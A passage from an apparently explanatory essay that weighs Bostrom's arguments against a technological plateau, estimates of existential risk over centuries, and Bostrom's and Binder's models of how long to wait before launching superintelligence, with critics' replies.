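- Plateau. Technology stays near its present level, or rises somewhat and then stops.
- Posthumanity. Technology or wealth grows so far that the human condition changes radically, whether or not anyone alters human biology.

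Recurrent collapse is unlikely because its cause would have to be powerful enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never powerful enough to kill everybody. Every collapse in history has been local, with other societies carrying on. Even if the whole world entered such a cycle, it could end in any round. If there were a 5 per cent chance per round that humanity either died out or broke through to a posthuman condition, the cycle would have only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 rounds.

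Bostrom's case against a plateau starts from his *technological completion conjecture*. According to this conjecture, unless research and development effectively stop, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide, a condition called *technological maturity*. Funding may determine which capabilities come first, but as instruments and knowledge improve, even a neglected technology becomes easy enough for a small group to develop.

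He mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed.

A plateau at the present level would mean that we had reached our final condition during a period of exceptionally fast change, which Bostrom finds implausible. A plateau somewhat higher up would need an explanation, and he knows of no physical law that would prevent a posthuman condition. Difficulty alone would only delay us if we could divide the problem into steps and solve them one by one. We would be stopped for good only if every route depended on systems too complex to build by trial and error. Biotechnology might be blocked in this way, but he thinks it unlikely that nanotechnology and artificial intelligence would be too.

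This reply is weaker if all the routes share an obstacle. Good ideas may become harder to find in every field, as they have in chip-making, while a shrinking population supplies fewer researchers. Progress could then shrink from century to century and level off without research ever stopping, just as the gains of Walsh's self-improving machine keep halving. Machines that did research could remove the shortage of researchers, but then avoiding a plateau would depend on building them.

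### Could humanity decide to stop?

People might also choose not to go further. Bostrom thinks anyone who predicts this has to explain four things:

1. How enough people come to oppose further development.
2. How they stop it everywhere, including in secret laboratories.
3. How the ban survives for tens of thousands of years.
4. How they achieve all this without measures, such as worldwide mind control, that would themselves make the human condition posthuman.

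Societies have turned technologies down. China's rulers ended their great ocean voyages in the 1430s. Concorde carried its last passengers in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a technology being refused before it was developed. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would not stop them.

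Most of these cases fall short of a global and permanent refusal. Portuguese ships reached China within a century of the last great Chinese voyage, and other countries still build nuclear reactors. Nearly all countries have joined a treaty against biological weapons, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it conceivable that some are developing them in secret. Concorde is a better example, because the whole world has gone without supersonic airliners for more than 20 years. But engineers still know how to build them, and the completion conjecture concerns only which capabilities people obtain.

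Bostrom accepts that people may obtain a capability and never use it. This leaves a gap in the case for posthumanity, because a technologically mature civilisation could know how to extend life to a thousand years and decide against it. He must also assume that someone would eventually use such capabilities. That is likely given many countries and long stretches of time, but it doesn't mean that everybody would use them. The Amish live without cars among neighbours who drive, and some communities might similarly keep a recognisably human life in a mostly posthuman world. The four futures describe civilisation as a whole, so they leave out this way of keeping the human condition. It would depend on powerful neighbours continuing to leave those communities alone.

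A ban for everyone is much harder to sustain. If it had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in any century, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. A 90 per cent chance would require a risk of about 0.1 per cent per century. A ban could last indefinitely if the risk kept falling quickly enough. For example, if the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every century, the ban would have a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever.

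Bostrom allows that a very stable government with powerful surveillance might hold civilisation at a plateau. People living under it would have the abilities we have today, but their lives would be very different from ours, so keeping human ability fixed could require changing much of the rest of the human condition.

### How dangerous is standing still?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. If every century carried the same risk, the chance of getting through ten of them would be

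$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.16$$

Ord's figure is a judgement about one century, and others have judged the risk quite differently. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries, or about 7 per cent per century. Rees, the astrophysicist who debated Deutsch, gave us no better than even odds of surviving the present century. Bostrom adds that people who think the danger is great may be more likely to write books about it, so published estimates may be too high.

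Most of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates comes from technology. He puts the risk from AI at one in ten, the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and the risk from all natural causes together at one in 10,000. If a halt to research removed the AI and pandemic risks and left everything else unchanged, a risk of about one in 30 would remain. If that risk stayed the same each century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 71 per cent.

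There is better evidence about natural risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is

$$e^{-\mu t}$$

If the natural risk of extinction were one in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million. At one in 87,000 a year, it would be one in ten. They therefore conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. If they start from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the second bound falls to one in 870,000.

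| Assumed risk | Chance of getting through ten centuries |
|---|---|
| One in six per century | 16% |
| One in 30 per century | 71% |
| One in 14,000 per year | 93% |
| One in 87,000 per year | 99% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that humanity's long survival is evidence against a high rate of natural extinction, even though only a surviving species can examine its own record. If natural extinction were common, the few species lucky enough to develop science would mostly have done so early, with a shorter record than ours. When they model the development of science as a single step that happens by chance, correcting for this selection bias changes their limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The correction could be large only if developing science took a nearly fixed and very long time, which they think implausible.

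Seth Baum, a researcher cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, also cautions that our ancestors' survival doesn't show how a modern civilisation, with its particular weaknesses, would cope with the same natural disasters. A volcanic eruption that foragers could survive might do far more damage to people who depend on global trade for food.

A halt could therefore keep the risk well below a constant one in six, but it would not return the risk to its Stone Age level, because about 12,500 nuclear warheads would still exist. Research also protects us, for example by letting astronomers track 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

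The risk could also fall without a halt. Bostrom mentions the view that the next few centuries are a critical phase, after which space colonies or superintelligent planning would make civilisation much safer. If the risk began at one in six and halved every century, we would have a 70 per cent chance of getting through ten centuries, and almost the same chance of getting through a thousand. But greater intelligence also creates risks, which could just as well make the overall risk rise.

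### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Keeping the human condition as it is would also harm individuals, since about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in practically every intellectual field. He compares launching it to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. The patient may die during surgery but will die before long without it. If she waits, a more skilful surgeon may become available, but the disease could kill her first.

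In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch would bring medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching now rather than never increases average remaining life when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x < 0.97$$

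This figure is so high because the calculation assumes that success would give people 1,400 more years of life. If success gave them only 60 more years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The calculation also treats a small chance of an enormously long life as worth the same as a certainty of 40 more years. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he adjusts for this in later models.

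We could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the present risk of catastrophe, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}$$

Suppose the risk is now 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, so *r* is about 0.105. Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> at 1/1400. The best wait is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19 per cent. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die that year who would have survived the launch. Launching at once gives 700 expected years of life, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910.

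However, the death rate in this model is too high for the near future. The model's rate is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, but the current rate is about 0.8 per cent (170,000 deaths a day among some 8.2 billion people), because most people are far from old age. With a rate of 1 per cent, to allow for people now alive growing older, the best wait rises to 17 years and the risk at launch falls to 8 per cent.

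The most common objection is that the calculation counts only people who already exist. If everyone dies, all later generations lose their chance to exist. At 9.4 years, people now alive neither gain nor lose from waiting a little longer, but future people still gain from the lower risk. So in this model, anyone who gives future people some weight should wait longer.

A limit to waiting remains even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, because another catastrophe could happen first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares these two dangers. If we take Ord's estimate without the part due to AI, the other risks amount to one in 15 per century, or about 0.07 per cent a year. It is then best to wait until a further year would reduce the risk from AI by no more than it added from everything else:

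| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people's years of life, with 2.5% dying each year | 9 years | 19% |
| Existing people's years of life, with 1% dying each year | 17 years | 8% |
| Only the survival of humanity | 41 years | 0.7% |

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity under his own assumptions. All these figures also assume that someone can choose the date and that safety improves during the wait.

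Bostrom warns that attempts to pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret or military programmes. He favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully, when researchers can test the actual system. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still expects people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration, even though the critic thinks it leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

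Bostrom replies in the same discussion that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but that it may be one part of a sounder view. In his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left this out because of length. When another critic said that societies obviously shouldn't decide by counting only existing people, he answered in a thread on the paper that they usually decide on a narrower basis, since voters and governments care relatively little even about living people in other countries.
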